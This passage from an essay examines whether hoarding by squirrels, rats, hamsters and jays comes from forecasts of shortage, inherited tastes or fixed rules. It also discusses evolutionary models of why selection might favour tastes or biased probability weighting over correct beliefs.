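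The mistake is easiest to make in research on wishful thinking, where people almost by definition have a stake in the event. If a hundred husbands bet as though their wives had a 75% chance of survival and only fifty of the wives survive, hope may have distorted the husbands' judgement. Tsakas doesn't deny that this happens, but warns that the measurement alone could produce the same gap, because a hundred men like Mr Smith, each with an accurate belief, would place the same bets.

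## Animals that store food: hoarding with and without a forecast

A squirrel that buries acorns in October could be like any of the four households that store food. It may overestimate the danger of a lean winter, dread lean winters more than most squirrels do, or enjoy having acorns in the ground. Or it may follow a rule triggered by some cue, without expecting anything about winter.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks a squirrel buries nuts by following a rule, without knowing about the future. He says that as the days shorten, less light enters the squirrel's eye, and the squirrel runs a "nut burying program" the way a computer runs software (Chedd, 2009, *Squirrels Bury Nuts, But Are They Planning Ahead?*). Gilbert gave this explanation in a conversation with the actor Alan Alda and cited no experiment.

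His idea is hard to test. Even if squirrels bury more nuts when the days are short, a squirrel with a forecast might do the same, because short days are good evidence that winter is coming. Researchers also can't tell a squirrel that the chance of a shortage is 0.02. It can learn this only from experience, as food keeps arriving. Until it does, a squirrel with a forecast will look just like one that follows a rule.

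An experimenter with lamps and a feeder could still make progress. She could give the squirrel an artificial autumn every year and never let food run short. She could switch the lamps to midsummer light in October and change nothing else. She could also play a tone before every lean week, when the squirrel has nothing to store. Later, she could play it when the squirrel has nuts. Since the squirrel has never stored anything after hearing the tone, it can't have formed a habit of doing so.

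| What drives the storing | Autumn light, food never short | Midsummer light in October | The tone, with nuts to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of shortage | fades as the squirrel learns | falls if it judges the season by the light | rises at once |
| A liking for the store | goes on | goes on | no change |
| A rule set off by short days | goes on | stops | no change |

The pessimistic and averse households both belong in the first row, because both act on a probability of shortage. If the tone makes the squirrel hungry, and hunger makes it store more, its storing will rise without any forecast, so the experimenter should check whether the tone also makes it eat more.

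### Rats that went hungry in infancy

Most of the laboratory work is on rats. In the usual experiment, a door leads from the rat's cage to an alley with a bin of food pellets at the far end. The experimenter opens the door for perhaps half an hour a day and counts the pellets the rat brings back. Stamm writes in *Hoarding* that a rat usually ignores the bin for several days and then starts abruptly, sometimes fetching as many as 120 pellets in half an hour.

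In 1941 the psychologist J. McV. Hunt published a study of whether hunger early in life changes how much a rat hoards as an adult. Bentley (1967), in *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding, Nest Building, and Avoidance*, reports that Hunt found more hoarding in adults that had been through early feeding frustration, as did a second study that he and three colleagues published in 1947. Du Preez (1962), in *The persistance of the effects of certain aspects of infantile experience*, credited Hunt with encouraging a great deal of research on early experience, but thought that its main idea, that early shocks have especially lasting and widespread effects, was "very imperfectly demonstrated". Beach and Jaynes (1954), in *Effects of Early Experience Upon The Behavior of Animals*, had already called much of the evidence in the field "equivocal and of undetermined reliability". Guerra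 (1973), in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats*, was still investigating the question three decades after Hunt. It seems safest to treat the effect as plausible, bearing in mind that Hunt took part in both the original study and the repetition.

If the effect is real, it could still come from a forecast. Suppose a rat keeps a tally of hungry days. If it goes hungry on 10 of its first 30 days, it expects hunger one day in three. After 70 more days of full meals, the tally is 10 in 100, so it still expects hunger one day in ten, while a littermate that always ate well expects none. The first rat hoards more because it has learned to expect hunger, even though that expectation is out of date.

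Early hunger might instead have given the rat a liking for a full cage, or lowered the level of hunger at which it starts to fetch pellets. More hoarding at one adult age fits all of these explanations. Researchers could separate them by continuing to feed both littermates well and tracking the difference in how much they hoard. That difference should shrink with every good week if the rat is keeping a running estimate of how often food runs short, but should stay the same if early hunger permanently changed its liking or its threshold.

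### Captive animals whose food never runs out

Stamm came closer to a guarantee test. He compared two inbred strains of rat, a hooded strain that hoarded a median of 47 pellets per trial and an Irish strain that hoarded 7. He then kept a pile of pellets in every cage at all times. The Irish rats had almost stopped hoarding by the fifth day, but the hooded rats were still hoarding some pellets after 16 days.

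The hooded rats started out hoarding more, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If "virtually stopped" means one pellet per trial, the Irish rats cut their hoarding by about a third each day. At that rate, the hooded rats would have been down to one pellet by about the tenth day. So the hooded rats either learned more slowly that food was plentiful or did some of their hoarding regardless of how plentiful it was.

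The pile of pellets makes the test harder to interpret. A rat that likes having a heap of food in its cage already has one, so it may stop hoarding for that reason, just as the household that takes pride in its stores would stop if somebody else filled its cellar. A better test would guarantee food by delivering a pellet whenever the rat was hungry, without leaving a pile.

Hamsters seem to adjust their hoarding to the size of their hoard. In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey limited the hours at which hamsters could get food. The hamsters ate no more at each meal but carried more away, and those that could keep their hoards stayed about as heavy as hamsters that fed freely. When the experimenters depleted or refilled the hoards, the hamsters changed how much they hoarded even though their body weight had not changed. They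 could be making a forecast that takes existing stocks into account, but they could also be responding to the current size of the hoard without any forecast, as a thermostat responds to the current temperature of a room.

Hunger is an even simpler trigger. In one early experiment that Bentley describes, rats on an enriched diet hoarded 0.9 pellets each, while rats given just enough ordinary food to maintain their weight hoarded 47.6. She points out that young rats on such a ration are underfed, so the experiment mostly compared hungry rats with full ones. Rats that spent the winter in an unheated attic also hoarded more as the temperature fell. In the wild, hunger and cold often accompany a shortage, so an animal that merely reacts to them can look far-sighted.

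In *Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans*, Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke (2013) reviewed animal research to see whether it could help explain hoarding in people. They cite evidence that male rats hoard only when they are short of nutrition but that females hoard even when they aren't, so present hunger can't fully explain the females' hoarding.

Some rats may value hoarding more than the food they store. Bentley describes a 1940s experiment in which Miller and Postman let rats that had grown up together hoard at the same time. Some preferred to take pellets from each other's cages rather than from the common bin, and the owners did not resist. Miller and Postman took this as evidence that hoarding itself was the goal. A rat storing food for a future shortage should mind losing it, although perhaps not much if it could easily steal it back.

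### Squirrels in a lean season and an abundant one

Wild squirrels adjust how they store food in ways that look a lot like economic planning. Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, tested marked fox squirrels on the Berkeley campus. They tested 10 squirrels in the summer of 2010, when the trees had little food, and 13 that autumn, when the trees had plenty. In each session they handed a squirrel 15 nuts, one at a time, in alternating runs of five peanuts and five hazelnuts, and filmed what it did with each nut.

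| | Summer (lean) | Autumn (abundant) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent caching a nut | 41.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds |
| Part of that time spent covering it | 8.5 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Hazelnuts stored, not eaten | 76% | 99% |
| Peanuts stored, not eaten | 22% | 41% |

The squirrels also travelled for about 34 seconds with a hazelnut and only 17 with a peanut. This makes sense if they are storing for later, because a hazelnut has a hard shell and keeps better, although a peanut provides more calories. Delgado and colleagues conclude that the squirrels monitor scarcity from season to season and from nut to nut, and suggest that they may be estimating the likelihood of scarcity in a Bayesian way.

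The squirrels clearly respond to value and scarcity, but a rule could produce the same responses. Imagine a squirrel that carries heavy, hard-shelled nuts twice as far as light, soft ones, and spends twice as long on each cache when it has recently been hungry. Heavy, hard nuts are usually better to store and hunger usually means that food is scarce, so this squirrel will match its effort to value and scarcity without representing either. Raising the price of storage identified the rule-following household because its rule ignored prices, but a rule can also take prices into account.

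The squirrels' haste in autumn doesn't require a forecast either. When nuts are everywhere, a squirrel that spends another 20 seconds on one cache has less time to bury the next nut. The squirrels stored more in autumn, roughly 21 of every 30 nuts compared with 15 in summer, but they could have done so either because they expected a hard winter or because they weren't hungry.

The squirrels also spent less time per cache as a session went on, at least with peanuts. A squirrel that forecasts might do this because a person handing out nut after nut suggests that food is plentiful. But Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that satiation from eating the peanuts, or tiredness, could also explain the change. A test of forecasting would have to show squirrels that food is plentiful without feeding them, perhaps by letting them see a large heap of nuts behind glass before the session. Delgado and colleagues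 also accept that day length must affect the seasonal results, that they studied only one summer and one autumn, and that they don't know whether the more careful caches were any safer.

The evidence from other squirrels is mixed. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022), a review, reports that grey squirrels in England chose where to cache using prior heuristics rather than current signs of risk. But it also reports that female red squirrels in North America seem to perceive that a mast year, a year of very heavy seed production, is coming, and have larger litters in anticipation. This is more impressive than anything the fox squirrels did, because the response comes before the food. Still, if the trees give some early sign of a heavy crop, a fixed response to that sign would be enough to explain the larger litters.

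### Jays that took more risks when they had more food

An animal can also look irrational when it isn't. *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality* (Nevai, Waite and Passino, 2007) discusses an experiment in which gray jays could take one raisin from 5 centimetres inside a tunnel or three from 45 centimetres inside another. Going deeper seemed more dangerous because a predator could trap the bird there. When the experimenters added to the jays' hoards, the birds tended to become bolder. Standard theory predicts that they would become more cautious, because a jay with a larger hoard needs the raisins less and has more to lose.

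It would be easy to conclude that the jays had misjudged the danger. Nevai and colleagues explain their choices by how much an extra raisin is worth. Suppose a jay's prospects of surviving and breeding, *V*, depend on the size of its hoard, *x*, as follows:

$$V(x)=\frac{x^m}{x^m+c^m}$$

Here *c* is the hoard that gives half the maximum prospects, and *m* sets how steeply they rise around that point. The curve is S-shaped. A few more raisins do little for a jay that will probably starve anyway, or for one that already has plenty, but they matter a great deal in between. The deeper tunnel offers *g* extra raisins and adds *d* to the chance of being killed, so its advantage is roughly

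$$g\,V'(x)-d\,V(x)$$

The first term is the gain in prospects from the extra food, and the second is the expected loss from the extra danger. Nevai and colleagues set *g* at 2 and *d* at 0.0016, and allow for errors and a bias towards safety. With *m* at 4.5 and *c* at 1,000, a jay enters the deeper tunnel about 23% of the time if it has 500 items, about 40% if it has 800, and about 10% if it has 1,500. More food can therefore make a jay bolder or more cautious without changing how dangerous it thinks the tunnel is.

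A gray jay stores tens of thousands of items a year, which on these figures should make it very cautious, yet it acts as though it has little. Nevai and colleagues answer that its effective hoard may be much smaller. Thieves and decay may have taken most of it, in which case the jay is right to act this way. Or the jay may count only what it stored recently, in which case it could be underestimating what it owns, and the fault would be in something like a belief after all. The same curve fits both explanations. Nevai and colleagues also set one of the model's constants from the jays' own choices, which helps the model fit.

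Western scrub-jays are central to the debate about whether animals plan. Raby and colleagues and Correia and colleagues both published experiments in 2007 on whether these birds store food for a future need, and other researchers have offered simpler explanations. To see why this is hard to settle, suppose a jay has just eaten well but stores food in a room where it will wake up hungry. Present hunger can't be the trigger, but if the jay has gone hungry in that room before, it may simply tend to store food in places where it once had none.

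An experiment could separate these explanations by using a coloured lamp to show the jay each evening which of two rooms it will wake up in. Neither room ever has breakfast, so the jay has gone equally hungry in both. One evening, it gets food to store for the first time. If the jay forecasts, it should store more food in the room the lamp indicates. If it stores food wherever it has gone hungry, it should use both rooms equally.

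Some storing is hard to explain by any forecast of hunger. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that scrub-jays store inedible objects when they have no food, and presume the habit is so ingrained that it persists anyway. Others have suggested that young birds in the crow family do this as play, or that birds hide worthless objects in front of others to learn how thieves behave. If the last suggestion is right, the behavior may be sensible. Stamm's rats, by contrast, refused wooden blocks that looked and smelled like pellets.

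### Has the dog changed its mind about barking?

A dispute about a dog raises the same problem in a simpler form. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why human preferences can be divided into beliefs and values at all. In the comments, one reader imagines a dog that is poked with a hot poker immediately after it barks. The dog stops barking, and he says that it now values barking less. Another reader replies that the dog's values haven't changed, because it always wanted to avoid pain and now believes that barking leads to pain.

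The first reader doubts that a dog can represent causes in this way. He suggests that the punishment just weakens the brain connections that lead to barking, which would leave it ambiguous whether a belief or a value has changed. His opponent answers that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting open an animal, and that a model in terms of beliefs and values only has to match the dog's behavior.

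That reply makes the dispute easier to settle than either of them seems to think, because the two accounts predict different behavior. Suppose the dog spends a week around the cold poker without barking and learns that the poker no longer hurts. If the dog was quiet because it expected barking to bring a painful poker, it should bark at the next visitor. If barking itself has become unattractive, or the connections have weakened, it should stay quiet until it happens to bark and nothing bad follows. Psychologists who study animal learning use a similar method, called devaluation, with food rewards.

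The first bark matters because a dog that resumes barking only gradually, after several unpunished barks, could be revising a belief or rebuilding a habit. Stamm says that rats with a continuous supply of food may keep hoarding at a high level for several days before the rate drops sharply, and that they resume at once when food is short again. This pattern could also come from either a forecast that updates slowly or a rule that depends on hunger.

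If the dog stays quiet after its week with the cold poker, the second reader's model has failed by his own standard. The first reader would still have to show that the dog now values barking differently, because weaker connections could keep it quiet even if it enjoyed barking as much as before.

### Can a rule be miscalibrated?

If a squirrel buries nuts only because the days are short, it has no estimate of the chance of a lean winter that we could compare with how often lean winters occur. We could calculate what probability would justify the rule, and with the households' figures it is anything above 0.1. But if a shortage is half as bad, the threshold rises to 0.2, although the squirrel hasn't changed. The threshold depends on our assumptions about how bad a shortage is, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the squirrel's own estimate.

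We can still judge how well the rule fits its surroundings. In a forest where most winters are lean, burying nuts when the days shorten works well, which may be why selection favoured it. In a park where people feed the squirrels all year, the same rule wastes effort. If a squirrel moves from the forest to the park and expects a lean winter, it is wrong, and a few easy winters could correct it. A squirrel that has only the rule isn't wrong after the same move, because it expects nothing.

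The hard cases fall between hoarding with a forecast and hoarding without one. If hunger in infancy lowers a rat's threshold for hoarding, the threshold preserves some information about how often food ran out, and one could call that an expectation. That description seems justified only if it helps explain more than the hoarding. An expectation should affect several decisions and change when the animal gets relevant new information.

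The red squirrels would be good subjects for this. If they expect a mast year, they should perhaps guard their old cones less closely as well as have larger litters, and guard the cones closely again if a storm destroys the new crop. If their guarding changes in this way, one could test their calibration by checking how often squirrels that expect a good year get one. If only their litters change, a rule that ties litter size to some sign on the trees explains the change as well as an expectation does.

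## Why natural selection may supply a taste in place of a correct expectation

The store-proud household values owning a store at 13 whether or not a shortage comes. Suppose its ancestors badly underestimated the danger of winter. Those who happened to like a full cellar would have stored enough food anyway, and more of their children would have survived. The taste would have produced the same behavior as a correct expectation.

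*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models how this could happen. It starts from the puzzle of why people want food, sex and many other things for their own sake, when natural selection favors only traits that lead to successful descendants. An agent that wanted only descendants, and worked out how best to have them, would seem likely to leave the most.

### When an agent does better with a taste

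The agent in the model makes one choice: whether to accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one situation to the next. The agent receives a noisy signal about each, uses the signals to estimate them, and then chooses.

The agent has to use the same rule, φ, for every signal. Suppose it judges a hunting trip by fresh tracks and the risk of famine by the last few harvests. The tracks may be much better evidence, but the agent can't give them more weight. Samuelson and Swinkels make this assumption because they doubt that selection could give anyone a correct prior for each kind of situation.

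Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. The act of accepting is worth *y*, whatever the outcome, so a positive *y* is a taste for the option. The agent accepts if

$$y+\delta>0,\qquad \delta=\varphi(s_p)-\varphi(s_q)$$

where $s_p$ and $s_q$ are the signals and δ is how much better the agent thinks accepting is. Write Δ for how much better it really is, *p* − *q*. Agents inherit *y*, mutations vary it, and the value that gives the best chance of success spreads through the population.

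If the agent reads its signals correctly, that value is zero. Whenever such an agent thinks the two options are equally good, they are equally good on average. It will sometimes choose wrongly because its signals are noisy, but a taste would only add to its mistakes. It eats only because it understands that eating helps it survive.

Now suppose the agent has a wrong prior and underrates food. When it thinks the options are equal, accepting is really better on average. An agent with a slight taste for food will accept in those cases and do better. A stronger taste does better still, until it starts to tip cases in which accepting is no longer an improvement. The best taste therefore satisfies

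$$E\{\Delta\mid\delta=-y\}=0$$

With this taste, the agent is torn between the options exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same signals would be.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The other probability, *q*, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise. Without a taste, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste provides nearly half the improvement that knowing *q* would.

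The taste corrects the agent's error in close cases, which may differ from its average error. Suppose the true advantage of accepting is always 0.1 plus half of the agent's estimate. When the agent estimates 0.4, the true advantage is 0.3, so it overrates the option. When it estimates −0.1, the true advantage is 0.05, so it wrongly refuses. If most of its estimates are high, it overrates the option on average, but a taste of 0.2 for the option still improves its choices. So a strong inherited liking for food doesn't show that our ancestors usually underrated food.

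### Why selection might not correct the belief

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change tastes much more easily than it can improve beliefs, and that even the best single rule for forming beliefs would leave errors in some situations. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, those whose taste for them serves them best will leave more descendants, and nobody needs to know about vitamin A. To supply correct beliefs instead, selection would have to build what we now know about nutrition into the brain by trial and error, and even a summary of that knowledge would run to thousands of pages.

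The agent can't easily learn what it needs from experience either. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine someone choosing between two ways of life. The first gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. The second reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each once, keeps whichever produced more offspring and tosses a coin after a tie will pick the better one only two-thirds of the time. Someone who inherited a taste for the better one will always pick it.

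Some dangers are especially hard to learn about. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp with a mushroom. If the swamp has poisonous snakes, each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom has a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing the eater and otherwise makes them ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but a single meal reveals that it is poisonous. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the swamp has snakes, and then crosses it safely 100 times, should still put the chance at about 47%. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that selection should favour a fear of snakes that persists even when people hear that a particular swamp has none. Such a fear would survive both the information test and the guarantee test.

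The argument about carrots is convincing for vitamin A but seems weaker for shortages. How often food runs out is a single number, and an inherited expectation of hard winters might be no harder to evolve than an inherited liking for full cellars. Samuelson and Swinkels would reply that the agent also needs to know how slowly to revise that number after some good years. Whether experience can change such an expectation is a separate question.

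### A household that underrates winter

A household lives in a valley where the chance of a shortage is 0.15, but it believes the chance is 0.005. Suppose the units now measure reproductive success, and that keeping a store lowers it by 10 while a shortage without a store lowers it by 100. A store prevents an average loss of 15 a year, but the household expects it to prevent a loss of only 0.5. It therefore doesn't store, and does worse by an average of 5 a year than if it did.

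Any taste for full shelves above 9.5 would make it store at the present cost. A taste of 14.5 does better, because the household then stores whenever the cost is below 15, which is the right rule at every price.

| Where it lives, and what it believes | Taste | What it thinks a store is worth | What a store adds to reproductive success | Result when a store costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley (0.15), believes 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 | does not store, loses 5 |
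| Valley (0.15), believes 0.005 | 14.5 | 15 | 15 | stores, gains 5 |
| Valley (0.15), believes 0.15 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 15 | stores, gains 5 |
| Safe town (0.005), believes 0.005 | 14.5 | 15 | 0.5 | stores, loses 9.5 |

The last row describes the same household after it moves to a town where shortages come once in 200 years. Its expectation is now correct, but the household has started to waste food. Telling it the true chance of a shortage won't help, because it already believes the right figure.

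Correcting its belief in the valley could do harm, because the taste evolved to offset the mistaken belief and helps only while that mistake remains. Once it knew that the chance was 0.15, it would count the danger and still enjoy the shelves, so it would give up as much as 29.5 for a store that adds only 15.

The taste for shelves also fits only one size of loss. If the household lost 40 in a shortage instead of 100, a store in the valley would be worth 6. A household with a correct belief and no such taste would value it at 6. This household, which still believes the probability of a shortage is 0.005, would value it at 0.2 + 14.5 = 14.7 and would store at a loss, because the 14.5 from its taste doesn't shrink when the loss does.

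Samuelson and Swinkels mention a similar case, the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter. They think we should resist it because we reasonably believe our odds of starving differ from our ancestors'.

### Does selection bend the probabilities instead?

Selection acts only on what agents do, so changing the probabilities they assign could work as well as changing their values. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that selection changed how people weigh probabilities.

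Their opening example is herders in northern Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but the herders prefer to keep both and buy more camels as they get richer. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has a nearly 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

The reason is that herds grow by multiplication. A herd that triples in good years and stays the same size in bad ones grows by a factor of 2 on average, but over one good year and one bad one it grows by only 3 × 1 = 3. A herd that grows by a steady 1.9 a year reaches 3.61. With a mean growth factor of μ and a variance of σ², the long-run growth rate is approximately

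$$a\approx\log\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

so variation always lowers it. Lineages multiply in the same way, and a year in which nobody survives ends one permanently. An agent that maximises the average number of surviving children each year therefore takes too many risks. Price and Jones show that giving extra weight to bad outcomes could correct this.

The weights they use depend on how the outcomes rank from best to worst. Let θ be the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A pessimistic agent replaces θ with some smaller number *w*(θ), which shifts weight from the good outcomes to the bad ones. For example, suppose *w*(θ) = θ⁸, which is extreme. A household that knows the chance of a shortage is 0.02 then gives a good year a weight of 0.98⁸, or 0.851, and a shortage the remaining 0.149. It acts almost exactly like the pessimistic household, which believes the chance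 is 0.15.

But the agent doesn't share that household's belief, because Price and Jones assume that it knows the true probabilities. It would respond to the information test and the guarantee test as the averse household does. So their theory does not explain why anyone would be miscalibrated.

Price and Jones also derive the weights by assuming that the agent's values can't respond to variation from year to year. Without this assumption, values could produce the same caution. An agent that used the true probabilities but valued each year's growth by its logarithm would choose the steady 1.9 over the risky 2. The formula is also an approximation for small fluctuations, and a drought that kills a whole herd is a large one. Price and Jones make a good case that selection favours caution when growth multiplies, but a much weaker one that the caution lies in how people weigh probabilities.

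### Unequal errors and biased beliefs

Error management theory seems to go further and predict false beliefs. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, start from the two errors someone can make when judging under uncertainty, a false alarm and a miss. If misses have regularly been more harmful over evolutionary history, selection should favour people who err towards false alarms.

In their example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Jumping away from a stick costs 1 and failing to notice a snake costs up to 50. If it costs 50, the agent should treat the thing in the grass as a snake whenever

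$$\frac{p(\text{evidence}\mid\text{snake})}{p(\text{evidence}\mid\text{stick})}>\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{50}=0.18$$

An animal should jump even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Since snakes are also rare, the chance that the animal is looking at one may be only 2%.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that none of this requires a false belief. They imagine the actor George Clooney in a bar. Being turned down is so much less harmful to him than missing an opportunity that he needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman. If 2% of women are receptive and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets and be turned down 98% of the time. His behavior is extremely biased even though his beliefs are accurate.

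They also calculate how probable an agent must think an event is before it acts. If failing to act when it should does *z* times as much harm as acting when it shouldn't, an agent that chooses without noise needs a probability of only 1/(1 + *z*). For the food-storing households, failing to store before a shortage leaves them 90 worse off than storing would have, and storing before a good year leaves them 10 worse off than not storing. So *z* is 9 and the threshold is 0.1, the same figure as before. If the chance of a shortage were 0.12, a perfectly calibrated household would store every year and not need the store in 88 winters out of 100.

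Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." By that definition, anyone who jumps believes there is a snake, even if she would bet heavily that it is a stick. The definition may be convenient for studying behavior, but it makes a false belief indistinguishable from sensible caution.

Defenders of the theory reply that people are not ideal reasoners. Johnson (2013) argues that people would have needed biases to behave adaptively, and ProSocial World's *Making the right mistakes* calls biases the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints. McKay and Efferson agree that if people can't form ideal beliefs, a distorted belief may be advantageous because of the behavior it produces. They think this is the theory's only new claim.

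The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why selection would distort the belief rather than a value. Samuelson and Swinkels start from the same limitation, but in their account selection produces a taste. Suppose a household knows that the chance of a shortage is 0.15 but feels a shortage as a loss of only 50, when it actually reduces the household's reproductive success by 100. The household values a store at 7.5 and doesn't store. Doubling its dread of a shortage would correct this, and so would raising its estimate to 0.3 or giving it a taste worth 7.5 for full shelves.

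The false estimate would affect every decision that depends on shortages. If money was worth the same to the household in every season, the false estimate would lead it to pay up to 30 for a ticket that returned 100 in a shortage, though the ticket was worth only 15. The taste wouldn't change what the household would pay for the ticket, but it wouldn't lead the household to plant hardier crops either. So a distorted belief seems more likely to evolve where many decisions need the same correction, and a taste where only one does.

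The best evidence for distorted judgement comes from people who report an estimate when they have nothing to avoid. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff and colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than sounds that were getting quieter at the same distance. Their answers are hard to explain as sensible caution, because they weren't dodging anything. But this is a bias in perception, and we may learn little from it about what people expect of next winter.

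In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for false beliefs that were useful in themselves and weren't just cautious policies of action. They accepted only positive illusions, the flattering views that people hold of themselves and their prospects. A hoarder who expects disaster is instead too pessimistic. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) list evolved bias alongside a simpler explanation, that some errors do more harm than others today. Before concluding that a household inherited an exaggerated fear, one should check whether storing is the right decision where it now lives.

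### Tastes that correct unsteady choices

A taste can be useful even if the agent has no false expectation to offset. In *Preferences as Heuristics* (2024), Mohlin and Rigos study an agent that sometimes picks the worse action because its thinking is noisy. It makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A taste for an action reduces the number of times the agent wrongly avoids it, called omission errors, but increases the number of times it wrongly takes it, called commission errors. If *x* is the true advantage of acting, κ the taste, and *q* now the probability of acting, the best taste maximises the average of

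$$x\,q(x+\kappa)$$

Suppose storing is better by 10 in four autumns out of five and worse by 10 in the fifth. Without a taste for storing, the household makes the right choice 70% of the time in either kind of autumn, and gains 5 a year on average compared with never storing. Now suppose it has a taste for storing worth 10, and its choices follow the logistic curve that Mohlin and Rigos use as an example. It then stores in 84% of the autumns when storing is better and in 50% of those when storing is worse. Its average gain rises to about 5.8, because the autumns in which the taste helps are four times as common.

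Mohlin and Rigos prove that an agent that never makes mistakes needs no taste, and that the best taste for an action stays the same or gets stronger as the action becomes more beneficial in the agent's surroundings. They prefer to think of tastes as spreading through culture and social learning. In that case, a family that moved from the valley to the safe town might lose its liking for full shelves within a few generations, much sooner than if the taste were genetic.

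Their model also makes it harder to infer beliefs from a taste. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, similarly argue that several well-known biases may be the best response to imprecision in the brain. So even if we knew that selection had given a household its love of full shelves, we couldn't conclude that its ancestors had underestimated winter, because they may have judged it correctly on average but chosen inconsistently.

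### Whose standard counts

By the standard of reproductive success, the taste for full shelves makes up for a mistaken belief. But the household simply likes full shelves, with no hidden estimate of the danger, and this liking is as much a part of its values as a liking for music. When the household moves to the safe town, its store is a waste of 9.5 by the evolutionary standard, but by its informed preferences it gains 5 a year, because it pays 10 for something worth 15 to it.

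Knowing where the taste came from doesn't show which standard to use. Suppose a store costs 20 and an adviser in the valley goes by reproductive success. By that standard the store adds only 15, so she would have to hide the true chance of a shortage from the household, which would buy the store if it knew. But the household would be glad to know, because by its own values the store would be worth 29.5. It is hard to see why an adviser should keep the household ignorant so that it has more descendants, if it has never wanted more.

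The evolutionary history doesn't show that the taste is good for the household either. Sunstein (2022), in *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations*, imagines two countries whose people have the same biases. In Darwinia the biases evolved, and in Durkheimia the culture passed them on. He sees no clear reason for policymakers to treat the two differently, because a bias can cause the same losses in both. By the same reasoning, a household that inherited its love of full shelves and one that learned it from a grandmother should get the same advice.

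*Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality* argues that even an ideally rational agent may care about a proxy rather than what it stands for. This counts against the objection that the taste is only a stand-in for safety, and that a rational household would drop it once safety no longer required it. The argument seems right for a household that would want full shelves even if it knew they were useless. But if the household says that it stores only to be safe, the history is relevant, because it suggests that the desire for full shelves is poor evidence of danger in the new town.

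Samuelson and Swinkels treat inherited tastes as a source of information. They think unease about a business deal, for example, is probably relevant, because judging whom to trust has mattered throughout human evolution. Heeding such a feeling is sensible for someone who shares the goal it evolved to serve and lives in conditions similar to those in which it evolved, but this doesn't oblige anyone else to adopt that goal.

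The household can also be wrong about its own taste. *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2010) distinguishes decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person feels afterwards. For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but those who live there are no happier than anyone else.

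Robson and Samuelson explain the gap by two limits. Pleasure has a maximum strength, and people make mistakes when two options feel nearly the same. It therefore helps if feelings readjust after each success, so that people can still feel the difference between their next options. A household with 40 sacks of grain should feel a clear difference between 40 and 50, even if last year it would have been delighted with 20. But if it had foreseen the readjustment, it would have had less reason to work for the first 40. Selection can therefore favour people who don't foresee it and so keep overestimating how much they will enjoy what they are working for.

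Here selection does favour a false belief, but the belief is about the household's own feelings, not about winter. Suppose the household in the safe town expects 14.5 units of pleasure from full shelves and gets 4. Including the 0.5 that the store saves, the household gives up 10 units for something worth 4.5. An observer could test for this mistake by having the household record how much it enjoyed its shelves each winter, then seeing whether it still filled them after reading the record.

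## Innate expectations that experience may not correct

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump. It could just as well be a dent lit from below, but people rarely see it that way, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Vision scientists call this assumption the light-from-above prior.

The psychologist Wayne Hershberger tested whether chicks have to learn to expect light from above by rearing them in cages lit from below. In results published in 1970, the chicks still told bumps from dents as if the light came from above, although their experience gave them every reason to expect the opposite. This seems to be an innate prior, an expectation that an organism inherits and has before any experience.

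People can revise the same expectation. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) had people touch shaded shapes to learn which were really bumps. The participants' assumption about where the light came from shifted, and the shift carried over to a different task, so the training had changed a general expectation and not just taught them the right answers for one set of pictures.

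The chicks may have had less evidence of their mistake than the people did, so the comparison doesn't show that chicks are less flexible. The people could discover directly by touch that they had misread a shape. A chick in a cage lit from below may seldom have had to work out a shape from its shading, which would have given it little chance to discover the mistake. An expectation can therefore survive a lifetime in the wrong surroundings either because it resists evidence or because the animal never encounters any.

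### How many good years it takes

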